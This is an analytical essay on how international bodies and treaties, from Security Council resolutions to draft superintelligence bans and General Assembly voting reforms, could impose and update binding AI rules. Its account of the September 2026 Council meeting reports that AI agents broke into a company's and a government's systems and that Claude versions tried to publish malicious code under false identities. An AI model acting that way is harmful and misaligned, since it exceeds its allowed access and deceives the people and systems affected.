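During an open debate before the vote on resolution 1540, India, Indonesia and other governments objected to the Council acting as a legislature. They argued that the Charter gives it the task of responding to particular threats, and that general rules should come from negotiations open to every state. India warned that legislating in this way could upset the balance between the Council and the General Assembly. Another objection was that the process was unfair, because the five permanent members could block any duty they disliked and any sanction against themselves, and so would be making rules mainly for others.

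Lawyers had debated the question before the Council passed either resolution. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program*, a 1996 study, reported that most people accepted the Council's "quasi-legislative" authority over threats to peace. But it also described as reasonable the view that the Council may not impose binding rules that go beyond a specific case.

The usual reply is that Article 39 of the UN Charter does not say a threat must come from a particular state, and that Article 41 gives examples of measures, not a complete list. The appeals chamber of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia read Article 41 this way in 1995, when it upheld the Council's power to create the tribunal, although it added that the Council's powers have limits. Defenders of resolution 1540 also argued that terrorists might get a weapon while governments spent years negotiating and ratifying a treaty.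 The resolution left each state to write its own laws, which helped overcome Pakistan's doubts enough for it to vote in favor as an elected member of the Council.

The reply has largely prevailed in law, because states have treated both resolutions as binding. The argument about fairness is harder to answer, especially for AI. The Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda* notes that the Security Council's permanent membership still reflects the world of 1945. No country in Africa or Latin America has a permanent seat, and neither does India. ICAO's elected Council is easier to defend, since its members can lose their seats and every state can report that its own rules differ from ICAO's standards.

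### The meeting of 23 September 2026

The Council had discussed AI several times since 2023, but the September meeting was its first on the safety risks of the most capable systems, including loss of human control. France, which held the Council's presidency that month, called the meeting after incidents that summer. One was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l’intelligence artificielle* (Puel, 2026) reports French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot's description of another, in which versions of Anthropic's model Claude broke into a company's systems and tried to publish malicious code under false identities. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister said that an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June.

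These incidents support the French argument that the subject belongs in the Council, since an AI system built in one country had entered a government's computers in another. France also argued that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge that could help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. A European diplomat quoted in The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip* said the issues fell "squarely within the Security Council's mandate". But the Council has never determined that AI is a threat to the peace under Article 39. It stretched the idea of such a threat in 2014, when it called the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security, though it ordered no binding measures.

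Four experts spoke first. According to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them. OpenAI's Sam Altman asked for common standards to measure what models can do. Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify each other's systems. Lautier's *OpenAI et Anthropic demandent à l'ONU d'encadrer l'IA, Washington refuse* reports that he also suggested a limit on how fast AI may improve itself, modelled on Cold War arms treaties. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face was less keen on restrictions, saying that his company had defended itself with a Chinese model because comparable American ones were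 too restricted.

The governments disagreed about what should follow:

- Barrot compared the moment to the start of the atomic age and said the international community "must now regulate AI", according to Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be*. He later called the meeting a first step in an effort that would take time but was irreversible.
- Michael Kratsios repeated the American objection to global governance. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*. He wanted the Council to share good practices and help countries build their own expertise.
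- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, but also said that each country should be free to choose its own AI products. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* reports that he wanted large technology companies to submit to legal regulation and public oversight.

China's position is closer to France's than to America's, but it is not support for legislation by the Council. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language report, Fu wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance, with a stronger voice for developing countries and a framework based on broad consensus. That description fits a body that includes every state better than it fits the fifteen-member Council. China also used the meeting to promote the new AI organization it hosts in Shanghai.

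Some smaller members also had doubts. FrenchWeb's *À l’ONU, les patrons de l’IA prennent place à la table* reports that Greece wanted the Council to examine AI's effects on peace without replacing the bodies that write technical rules. Latvia proposed an informal group of experts. Pakistan warned that a slowdown must not become a new way to control access to AI, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo objected to making developing countries apply standards they had little part in writing. The meeting produced no written agreement.

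The Council discussed technology again in November, during a debate on resolving conflicts. Guterres repeated his call for independent oversight and asked for common baselines for frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He cited aviation as a technology that people trust because governments held its makers accountable.

### A resolution on the model of 1540

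Press accounts of the September meeting mention no speaker who asked for a binding resolution. Amodei's proposed ban on using AI for biological weapons comes closest, and resolution 1540 arguably covers part of it already, because it requires states to prohibit non-state actors from developing these weapons, whatever tools they use. The Council has also asked states to take account of rapid advances in science and technology when they carry out the resolution. But the duty concerns the weapon, not the AI model that helps someone make it. Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that the resolution does not account for AI, which is intangible and has both civilian and military uses.

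A new Security Council resolution could regulate AI by copying the structure of Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. It might require every state to prohibit unlicensed training above a compute threshold, make developers test for dangerous capabilities and protect their models from theft, and report serious incidents to a committee. Governments would write their own laws to meet these requirements, as they did after 2004. Because no state could opt out, developers could not avoid the rules by moving to another country.

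Because of the veto, such a resolution could pass only if neither the United States nor China opposed it. It would therefore bind both or neither, whereas WHO's regulations can bind one without the other. If the other permanent members did not veto it and enough elected members voted for it, a resolution could make an agreement between the two, such as the one on AI incidents, a duty for every other state without further ratification.

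The Security Council would find it difficult to agree on binding AI rules. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* concludes that the permanent members do not agree enough even to create a Council body on AI, and recommends regular briefings and better use of existing committees instead. The United States and China, the two leading powers, have blocked each other on easier matters. In 2020 the Council took more than three months after WHO declared a pandemic to pass a resolution supporting a ceasefire in conflicts around the world, mainly because the two countries could not agree on whether to mention WHO. Russia, which has no leading AI developer, also has a veto. In April 2024 it vetoed an American and Japanese draft calling on states not to develop nuclear weapons for use in orbit, although thirteen members voted in favour.

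The United States led the way on both earlier resolutions, so its objection to global governance has not always extended to this kind of lawmaking. But those resolutions mostly required other governments to control terrorists and smugglers, whereas a frontier AI resolution would require the United States to control some of its own most valuable companies. It might more easily accept a rule against terrorists using AI or against the theft of models, which would leave those companies largely alone. Even new language on technology in counter-terrorism is contentious, though. UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026) reported tense talks over it in September, before a statement marking the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks.

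The veto would also affect every later change. If the resolution had no end date, any permanent member could veto a lower threshold and keep an outdated one in place. If the resolution expired after a few years, any of them could end it by vetoing its renewal. In March 2024, Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which ended the panel. A committee could revise the threshold, but the Council's committees normally work by consensus, so any of the fifteen members could block a change.

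The passenger records rule suggests a better arrangement, in which the Security Council could impose the general duty once and refer to standards that another body keeps up to date. This would also meet Greece's concern. If the resolution required states to follow the current version of those standards, later revisions would not need the Council's approval. The permanent members would probably want a strong say in that body, since they would be giving up their veto over the details.

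American courts would not enforce the resolution on their own. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), the D.C. Circuit, which later decided the methyl bromide case, held that private parties could not sue to enforce a Security Council resolution on Namibia. The UN Participation Act of 1945 lets the president carry out Article 41 measures, but it covers economic relations and communications with foreign countries and their nationals. It would be a weak basis for limiting how an American company trains a model in Texas, so Congress would probably have to pass a law first.

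## New AI organizations and draft agreements: who could change the rules

ICAO and the Security Council get their powers from founding treaties of the 1940s. A body made for AI would need its own founding text. Twenty-nine governments signed one in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, creating the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Researchers have drafted much stricter agreements, and an older proposal would shut countries with weak AI rules out of foreign markets.

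### The Shanghai organization

China proposed WAICO in July 2025 and will host its headquarters. The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body* lists Russia, Brazil, Serbia and Venezuela among the first signatories, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November WAICO had 38 founding members, not including the United States.

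The agreement needs three ratifications, two fewer than the Council of Europe's AI treaty. EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China's legislature approved it in November, making China the first founding member to do so. Two more countries could therefore bring it into force.

The agreement, which Magliveras has reviewed article by article, creates a Council and a Secretariat. The Council works as an Assembly because every member has a seat. Members must first make every effort to reach consensus. If they fail, two-thirds of those present and voting can decide, provided that at least two-thirds of all members attend. A member can leave with at least a year's notice.

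His account of the agreement mentions no Council power to bind members on AI rules. WAICO's functions, which are limited to civilian AI, include matching supply and demand among members, building their AI capacity and encouraging joint research. The function closest to rule-making is to "align and coordinate" members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards. That wording suggests that governments would adjust their own laws after discussion. WHO's Constitution, by contrast, lists the subjects on which its Assembly may adopt regulations and explains when they bind.

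Magliveras nevertheless suggests that WAICO could produce binding principles and guidelines for AI, with "no need for a treaty". He cites no article that would allow this. The best legal argument for his view is that organizations can have implied powers. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held that the UN has the powers it needs to perform its duties, even if the Charter does not mention them. But WAICO can coordinate rules without binding anyone, so a power to legislate is hardly essential to its work. The two-thirds vote doesn't support his view either, because a rule on how the Council decides doesn't establish that members must obey its decisions. The Council's decisions on annual contributions would, however, bind members, much as the General Assembly's budget decisions do.

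China's plans for WAICO also seem to have moved away from rules. When China proposed the organization, foreign ministry official Ma Zhaoxu said it would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*. By November 2026, its stated focus was practical cooperation and capacity building in developing countries.

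If the Council gained a power to bind, a minority of members could use it. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough with 29 members, but the correct figure is 14, because 20 members must attend and two-thirds of 20 is a little over 13. With 38 members, 26 must attend and 18 votes would be enough. He also warns that if only three states ratified, one could take decisions alone. However, two would have to attend, and both would have to agree unless one abstained, because one vote out of two is less than two-thirds.

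China would have no formal veto in a Council of 38. A binding WAICO rule on frontier training would also restrain Chinese developers but not American ones, so China would have little reason to want one.

### Two drafts of a ban on superintelligence

The strictest proposals come from people associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop companies and governments from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until they can do so safely.

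Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Any run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, whichever country it was in. Governments would have to keep any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The draft also restricts research into better AI algorithms.

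A similar draft treaty accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. *Article III* of that draft describes its institutions. In both drafts, a technical body proposes changes to definitions and thresholds, and an Executive Council controls that body. The drafts differ sharply on who sits on the Council and what the other parties may decide.

| | Draft accompanying the book | Scher and colleagues' draft |
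|---|---|---|
| Members of the Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with room for others |
| Lasting change to a threshold | Majority of the Council | Agreement of every Council member |
| Emergency change | The technical body's director acts at once, for 30 days | The same, but any Council member can veto it |
| Role of other parties | One vote each in a conference that meets at least once a year | No vote |
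| Change to the core text | Every party accepts it, or the Council recommends it and no party rejects it within 90 days | Agreement of every Council member |

The emergency power would be faster than any procedure in aviation, shipping or health. If waiting posed a security risk, the director could lower a compute threshold the same day. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it, so the looser rule would return if the Council could not agree.

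Under the book's draft, the Council can act with ten members present, in which case six votes could be enough to keep the lower threshold. The United States and China could both be outvoted, and neither is likely to accept that for its own companies. Scher and colleagues avoid the problem by giving each of them a veto. They argue that the Council should reflect who holds power over AI, and that a small Council can change the agreement more easily because each added state would bring another veto.

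The veto also protects the limit, because neither country could raise the threshold without the other. But if neither will agree to a change, the limit still loosens as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year, faster than the halving in the earlier illustration. At that rate, a new threshold that took sixteen months to bind, the WHO minimum, would be more than four times too high by then. Scher and colleagues propose the limits on research partly to slow this loosening.

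Both drafts would give the technical body and the Council a very broad power to move the boundary of forbidden research, which could make the work of thousands of people illegal. Under the Montreal Protocol, a new duty of that kind would require an amendment and ratification.

Article XIV of the draft treaty in *If Anyone Builds It* requires a formal amendment only for fundamental changes to the purposes of the main articles or to the voting procedures. A Council majority can change "specific definitions and implementation methods." A much wider definition of forbidden research might not count as a change of purpose, so a government joining the treaty would have a poor idea of what it had accepted.

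### Amendment by silence in 90 days

In the book's draft, at least a third of the parties must support considering an amendment, and all parties must then accept it. If the Council has recommended the amendment, a party's silence for 90 days counts as acceptance, but a single party can still block the change.

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has a very similar 90-day clause, but only for technical changes. If a party objects, the proposal goes to a conference of all the parties, which can approve it by a two-thirds vote. In 2019 the parties used this procedure to add Novichok nerve agents to the list of controlled chemicals, which took about twenty months from the first proposal to entry into force. The book's draft applies the silence rule to the treaty's core text and does not provide for such a vote if a party objects.

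WHO's experience suggests that this rule would seldom work. Seven governments rejected WHO's 2024 amendments because their parliaments could not approve them in time. More governments would be in that position with 90 days instead of WHO's ten months, and under this rule a single refusal would stop the amendment for everyone. The rule might work for a correction that no parliament needs to debate.

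Scher and colleagues drop both the unanimity requirement and the 90-day rule. The United States and China could together change any article for all the other parties without consulting them. No existing procedure relies on advance consent to this extent. Outvoted parties to the Montreal Protocol have at least had a vote, and small states help elect ICAO's Council. Under this draft, the other parties may take part in debates only if the Council invites them.

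### Leaving, or never joining

Scher and colleagues' draft has no opt-out, so a party that disliked a new threshold could only leave, on twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment or put them under the Council's control. The parties would also try to prevent countries that never joined from owning or operating such technology.

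Under the draft, parties could also take "Protective Actions" if a country, inside or outside the agreement, appeared to be working towards superintelligence. They would start with sanctions where time allowed, and as a last resort could use cyberattacks, seize chips or launch military strikes. States that stayed out could therefore be forced to observe the limits.

A treaty cannot take away the rights of states that have not joined it. The UN Charter allows force only with the Security Council's authorization or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". According to the draft, the speed and scale of the threat could justify acting first, but many governments reject pre-emptive strikes even against more familiar dangers. The Executive Council would review each action, and since it works by consensus, the United States or China could block any finding against itself. Countries that objected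 to the Security Council legislating for others would probably find this arrangement worse.

Making it hard to leave might also discourage countries from joining. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends a notice period for withdrawal of only four months. In Finke's scenario, a country outside the agreement acquires enough chips to train a model at the permitted limit, and the parties need to be free to respond before it overtakes them. The fastest frontier data center build took about four months. Most treaties require longer notice, and four months is at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites.

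A short notice period would also help a party that wanted to race ahead. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of China's, which are in second place. If the United States left, China would have only four months to respond. The twelve months in Scher and colleagues' draft, together with the surrender of chips, would protect China much better. Finke also assumes that parties cannot halt each other's AI development, in which case a government that felt trapped might simply cheat.

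Finke also asks who should decide when to raise the limits. In a review of earlier agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, Finke found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. A panel of experts could judge whether AI had become safe enough, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent leaving the decision to the panel. Finke recommends keeping the limits for a fixed period, during which a new organization would write the conditions for relaxing them. This would make it easier to agree on a first text, because governments could put off the hardest question, but it would also give companies time to lobby the people writing the conditions.

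Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist. They describe a gradual path that starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China, followed by secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. The full treaty comes only in the fourth of six stages. An Assembly vote could do little in the early stages, which depend on trust between the two governments.

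### Certifying countries

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed that countries enforce AI rules through trade. A new International AI Organization would certify countries, leaving each government to regulate its own companies. The system would work in four steps:

1. The organization sets minimum standards, such as licences for training models above 10²⁴ operations and for running large data centers.
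2. It checks whether each country has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
3. Participating countries refuse imports that contain or depend on AI from uncertified countries.
4. They may also refuse to export advanced chips and other AI inputs to those countries.

Governments could begin linking trade to certification without a treaty, by changing their own import and export laws. A country could still refuse a new standard, but it would risk losing its certificate and its access to foreign markets. Opting out of WHO's health regulations has minor consequences by comparison. Certification would also discourage the kind of split that left parties to those regulations with three versions of the text, because every certified country would have to meet the current standard.

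Punishing a country that breaks the rules usually costs the governments that do it, so each would rather leave the job to others. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of trade restrictions a condition of certification. A government that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would then risk its own certificate. They concede that the same rule could lead other countries to leave if a large market did.

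The proposal borrows from aviation, where a country with weak safety oversight can lose its airlines' access to foreign airports, and from the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. The task force has about 40 members, and its recommendations are not legally binding. But it publishes lists of countries that fall short, and banks treat business with those countries as risky. More than 200 countries and territories have committed to its standards. It can also act fast, as it did in October 2001, when it adopted new recommendations on terrorist financing seven weeks after the 11 September attacks. In the earlier illustration, a threshold changed that quickly would be only about 10 percent too high.

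Trager and colleagues cite Steven Hoffman and colleagues' 2022 review of research on treaties as evidence that agreements with a trade component are much more likely to work. But the review's main, narrower finding was that treaties governing trade and finance achieved their aims, while most others did not. A safety treaty enforced through trade does not clearly belong in the successful group, although the review did find that enforcement could improve treaties in other fields.

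Certification would be harder to enforce for AI than for aircraft. An airport can turn away a plane, but a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. A rule covering every product that AI had helped to make would now cover a large part of world trade. A narrower rule for AI services and chips would be easier to enforce and would still put pressure on most countries, though less on the United States and China, which have large home markets. It would not restrain military development, which Trager and colleagues deliberately left out.

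Trager and colleagues also leave open who would govern the organization. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, reserves seats on its board for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology. They suggest that an AI body could do the same, reassigning seats as countries moved ahead or fell behind in AI, while still giving other countries a say. They also mention weighted voting and consensus. The United States and China would probably insist on a strong position under any of these arrangements.

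To update a compute threshold, the organization would need to know how efficient the best algorithms are, but companies keep that secret. Trager and colleagues suggest that a government could recommend a new threshold without giving its technical reasons, as governments share intelligence with the IAEA without revealing their sources. Rivals might well suspect the recommendation was meant to slow them down.

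The organization could inspect AI companies directly at the request of governments that lack their own experts. This would help with the kind of weak national oversight that ICAO's audits have found in aviation.

Trager and colleagues hoped that a global summit would set milestones and that governments would agree on the organization's structure within six months. The United Kingdom hosted an AI safety summit in November 2023, but no government has created such an organization since. Several governments have instead set up institutes to study and test advanced AI. Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty that would let a network of these institutes audit models and pause their development when the risks are unacceptable.

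Governments now restrict access to AI markets and chips, but for reasons other than enforcing an international standard. The EU's AI Act places duties on every company that sells a general-purpose model in Europe, whatever its home country's laws. The United States limits chip exports to China on national security grounds. China could not get those limits lifted by adopting better safety rules, so they give it no reason to accept an international standard.

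## Proposals to let the General Assembly make law

Older proposals, which are not specific to AI, would let the UN General Assembly make law. All 193 UN members vote there, but the Assembly can only make recommendations. Governments considered an international assembly with law-making power in 1919, and refused to give the General Assembly that power in 1945. Later proposals try to make the idea acceptable by changing how votes are counted.

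### The refusals of 1919 and 1945

In 1919 the Paris Peace Conference set up a commission to design the International Labour Organization (ILO), whose conference would write conventions on matters such as working hours. The French and Italian delegations wanted to oblige governments to ratify any convention that the conference passed by a two-thirds vote, whether or not their parliaments approved. Under their proposal, a government could appeal to the Council of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, which could ask the conference to reconsider. If the conference confirmed its decision, the government would have no further appeal.

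Most of the commission disagreed. In its report to the peace conference, it predicted that many states would refuse to join, or would leave later, rather than risk their economies by carrying out labour rules they had not accepted. The commission chose a weaker duty that still exists. A government must put each convention before its parliament or another competent authority, normally within a year, but that body may reject it. Article 20 of WHO's Constitution imposes a similar duty. The commission also adopted a resolution expressing the hope that the labour conference would one day be able to pass resolutions with the force of international law, which it still cannot do.

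The Philippines, then a year from independence, took up the idea at the San Francisco conference that wrote the UN Charter. The Philippine Delegation's *Proposed Amendments to the Dumbarton Oaks Proposals* (1945) would have given the General Assembly "legislative authority to enact rules of international law". The procedure had three steps:

1. The Assembly enacts a rule and submits it to the Security Council.
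2. The Council can approve the rule by a majority vote, which makes it binding on all UN members.
3. If the Council does not act within 30 days, the rule binds them anyway.

The delegation also wanted to remove the permanent members' veto. Most Council decisions would have needed a majority of the five permanent members and a separate majority of the six others, much like the double majority in the ozone treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union could then have both voted against a rule and still been bound by it.

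The conference committee rejected the law-making proposal by 26 votes to 1, with only the Philippines in favour. The United Nations' *The Work of the International Law Commission* (2012) records that governments were "overwhelmingly opposed" to law-making by the UN. They also rejected a milder proposal to let the Assembly impose certain general conventions on states by majority vote, but supported a power to study and recommend, which became Article 13.

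The great powers may have agreed to equal votes in the Assembly because it would have so little power. *The General Assembly*, a chapter in a 2020 book by Augusto Lopez-Claros, Arthur Dahl and Maja Groff, calls this explanation plausible and credits it to the American lawyer Grenville Clark, who took part in the debates of the time. If it is right, giving the Assembly law-making power would also mean reopening the question of how it votes. Nearly all later proposals would give it that power and change how it votes.

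### The Binding Triad

An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2006) repeated an old complaint that the Assembly stands for "one nation, one vote and no power". It recommended looking again at the Binding Triad, which Richard Hudson of the Center for War/Peace Studies in New York had promoted for years. Each state would still cast one vote, but the UN would count the votes in three ways:

1. by the number of states in favour
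2. by the share of the world's population that lives in those states
3. by the share of the UN's regular budget that those states pay

A resolution would bind every member if it passed on all three counts. Sources differ on the majorities required. Wikiwand's *Binding Triad* gives them as two-thirds of the Assembly and a majority of world population, while other accounts give two-thirds on all three counts. This difference could decide whether an AI rule passes.

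Suppose the Assembly votes on a limit of 10²⁶ operations for training an AI model, and every member except the United States and China votes for it. The states in favour make up 191 of 193 members, or 99 percent. According to the figures in *The General Assembly*, the United States has 4.35 percent of the members' combined population and China 18.5 percent, so the states in favour have 77.1 percent. For the years 2019 to 2021, the United States paid 22 percent of the budget and China 12 percent, so the states in favour paid 66 percent. The rule would easily pass if it needed states paying a majority of the budget, but would narrowly fail if it needed two-thirds.

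| Voting against | States in favour | Population in favour | Budget in favour | Majority of population and budget | Two-thirds on every count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 99.5% | 95.7% | 78.0% | Passes | Passes |
| United States and China | 99.0% | 77.1% | 66.0% | Passes | Fails |
| China and India | 99.0% | 63.6% | 87.2% | Passes | Fails |

China's share of the budget has since risen to about 20 percent. The newer figures don't change any of the results, but the supporters in the second row would pay 58 percent and fail by a wider margin.

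The stricter version would therefore let the United States and China block a rule together, but neither could do so alone. An American government would probably not accept a system in which it could not stop a rule supported by China and everyone else, since it regards China as its main rival in AI.

The Triad answers the fear that many small countries would dictate to a few large ones. The 129 members that pay the least make up two-thirds of the Assembly, but together they paid only 1.6 percent of the budget from 2019 to 2021, far too little to pass a binding resolution by themselves.

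### Weighted voting

Joseph Schwartzberg, an American geographer, wanted to replace equal votes in the Assembly with weighted ones. He proposed that the Assembly make binding decisions "in carefully defined spheres of concern", with one Charter amendment to reform the Assembly and another to reform the Security Council (Schwartzberg 2004).

In his formula, a country's share of the vote is the average of its shares of world population (*P*), contributions to the UN budget (*C*), and UN membership (*M*). The membership share is 1/193, or about 0.52 percent, for every country.

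*W* = (*P* + *C* + *M*) / 3

Lopez-Claros and his co-authors adapt the formula by using each country's share of the world economy for *C*. They measure that share by averaging output at market exchange rates with output adjusted for local prices, which raises the weight of poorer countries. For the United States, the calculation is (4.35 + 19.98 + 0.52) / 3, or 8.28 percent.

| Country | Population (*P*) | Economy (*C*) | Membership (*M*) | Share of the vote (*W*) |
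|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 18.52% | 16.95% | 0.52% | 11.99% |
| United States | 4.35% | 19.98% | 0.52% | 8.28% |
| India | 17.89% | 5.40% | 0.52% | 7.94% |
| Germany | 1.10% | 3.99% | 0.52% | 1.87% |
| Lesotho | 0.03% | 0.00% | 0.52% | 0.18% |

Under weighted voting, the United States and China would together have about 20 percent of the vote, compared with 1 percent today. The two AI powers would have more influence over a rule, but they could still be outvoted, because they would need a third of the vote to block a two-thirds decision. Even with India, they would have only 28 percent.

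Small countries would lose much of their voting share. Lesotho's would fall by almost two-thirds, although the membership term would still leave it with about ten times what its population and economy alone would justify. *The General Assembly* treats this term partly as a political concession, because many small states would have to vote for the amendment. Its drawback is that citizens of small countries would still have more weight than citizens of large ones, much as a Wyoming resident has about 70 times the weight of a Californian in the US Senate. The formula could also reward governments for faster growth in population or output, even if that growth harmed the environment.

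In *World Peace through World Law*, Clark and the lawyer Louis Sohn had earlier proposed a simpler system that grouped countries by population and gave every country in a group the same number of representatives. Lopez-Claros and his co-authors update this system and find that China, India and the United States would each have 5.3 percent of the vote. They prefer Schwartzberg's formula, but only temporarily, until better measures of human welfare are available.

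Their redrafted Charter would let the Assembly pass laws that bind people as well as states. The Assembly could legislate mainly on security, disarmament and the global environment, so it would have no general power over civilian AI. It could take on more powers in steps, with a review by its members every five years, and power over AI might be one of them. Individual representatives would replace the diplomats who now cast a single vote for each country. National legislatures would choose the representatives for the first eight years, voters would elect at least half for the next eight, and voters would elect all of them after that. An American representative could therefore vote for an AI limit that the president opposed.

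### The Second Charter

Some of the same people later redrafted the whole Charter. The Global Governance Forum's *A Second United Nations Charter* (2024), a project that Lopez-Claros directs, came from scholars, lawyers and former officials, not governments. It keeps one vote for each state in the General Assembly and adds a Parliamentary Assembly of 400 to 800 members to represent the world's people. Larger countries would have more seats, but fewer per person than small ones. Each country would have at least two seats and at most a tenth of the total.

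Article 15 of the draft would let the two assemblies make law in an emergency:

1. Both assemblies determine that an urgent situation "threatens human species survival in whole or in part".
2. Each assembly approves a resolution by a four-fifths vote. If everyone voted, this would take 155 states in the General Assembly and 640 members in a Parliamentary Assembly of 800.
3. The resolution binds every state and overrides conflicting treaties. It can also apply directly to companies and other non-state actors.
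4. The International Court of Justice can review whether the resolution is lawful. It must restrict states only as far as strictly necessary, treat them equally and respect human rights.

The third step would go further than the existing procedures in health, transport and ozone, which work through governments. A resolution could impose prohibitions directly on AI developers, although national courts would still have to be willing to enforce them.

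Neither Article 15 nor the drafters' commentary on it mentions AI. The commentary names environmental catastrophe, weapons of mass destruction and pandemics as the most obvious uses, without limiting the power to them. If both assemblies concluded that losing control of advanced AI could destroy humanity, they could use the power. Most AI safety rules would be harder to justify this way. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face was serious but did not endanger humanity, so the Court could strike down a general duty to report such incidents. The draft also reserves action on threats to the peace for the Security Council. That could cause problems if the Council took up AI on those grounds, as France wants.

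The four-fifths requirement protects large groups of states more than it protects a single reluctant power. The drafters' sample allocation of 800 seats gives China and India 38 each and no other country more than 20. Blocking a resolution would take 161 seats, and the United States and China together would have at most 58. To block one in the General Assembly, they would need 37 other states to join them.

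The draft has another way to bind a major power, with a lower voting threshold. If a permanent member vetoes a Security Council resolution, the two assemblies can put it into effect by a two-thirds vote in each. The draft's introduction describes this as a power for exceptional situations, but the article itself sets no such condition. An AI resolution modelled on resolution 1540 could therefore bind the United States despite an American veto, without anyone having to show that humanity was in danger, as long as enough other Council members had voted for it.

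Because governments might find these proposals too ambitious, the drafters suggest starting by giving one council the power to legislate on a single urgent subject, such as greenhouse gases. They would extend that power once governments trust how the council uses it.

### Two-thirds of the members and all five vetoes

Each of these designs requires amending the Charter. Under Article 108, an amendment needs a two-thirds vote in the Assembly and then ratification by 129 of the 193 members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council.

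Under Article 109, two-thirds of the Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council can call a conference to review the Charter, and no permanent member can veto that decision. Changes that the conference recommends still need the same ratifications as an ordinary amendment. In 1955 the Assembly decided in principle to hold such a conference at a suitable time, but it has never held one. Heba Aly, who directs the Article 109 Coalition, a campaign for a review conference, contributed to the Global Governance Forum's *Protocols Complementary to the Second United Nations Charter*.

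UN members have amended the Charter on only three occasions, and never to give the Assembly more power.

| Adopted | What changed | In force | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1963 | Security Council enlarged from 11 members to 15, and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27 | August 1965 | 1 year 8 months |
| December 1965 | Security Council votes needed to call a review conference raised from seven to nine | June 1968 | 2 years 6 months |
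| December 1971 | Economic and Social Council enlarged from 27 members to 54 | September 1973 | 1 year 9 months |

The first of these changes shows that the permanent members' early opposition need not be final. France and the Soviet Union voted against enlarging the Security Council, and the United Kingdom and the United States abstained, but all four had ratified the change by August 1965. They gave up little, since each kept its veto, whereas an Assembly that could legislate would take away much of what the veto protects.

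An amendment letting the Assembly make law without ratification would itself be very difficult to ratify. In the United States, two-thirds of the Senate would have to agree to let foreign governments make law for American companies. A Senate willing to accept that would almost certainly ratify an ordinary AI treaty too, since that would be a much smaller concession. The amendment would help only later, when the Assembly wanted to change the rules or regulate something new.

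A group of states could avoid Article 108 by signing a separate treaty in which they promise to obey any Assembly resolution that passes the Triad's three vote counts. No permanent member could veto this treaty, but it would bind only the states that joined. The United States and China could stay out, as they can with any treaty.

### Should a state be bound by a vote it lost?

In *Against Consent* (2012), the American legal scholar Andrew Guzman argued that international law relies too heavily on each state's consent. If any state can refuse, governments can agree only on rules that leave every state better off, unless the others compensate the losers. This blocks rules that would do a great deal of good overall but leave an important state worse off. Guzman accepted that consent protects states from exploitation by a majority, but thought lawyers gave this benefit too much weight against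 the problems that consent leaves unsolved.

The costs of a limit on frontier AI would fall mainly on two countries with leading developers, while people everywhere would benefit from a lower risk of disaster. Compensation helped bring developing countries into the ozone treaty, but it would be less practical here because the states bearing the costs are the two largest economies.

The main objection is about sovereignty. A government answers to its own citizens, who cannot vote out the foreign governments that outvoted it. The Second Charter's drafters reply that states would give up as little sovereignty as possible, only to address threats to human survival and under a court's supervision, and would gain a better chance of avoiding catastrophe. This is a reasonable offer to a government that already fears the catastrophe. But the Trump administration also sees falling behind China as a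 danger, and it would see an Assembly that could limit American companies as part of that danger.

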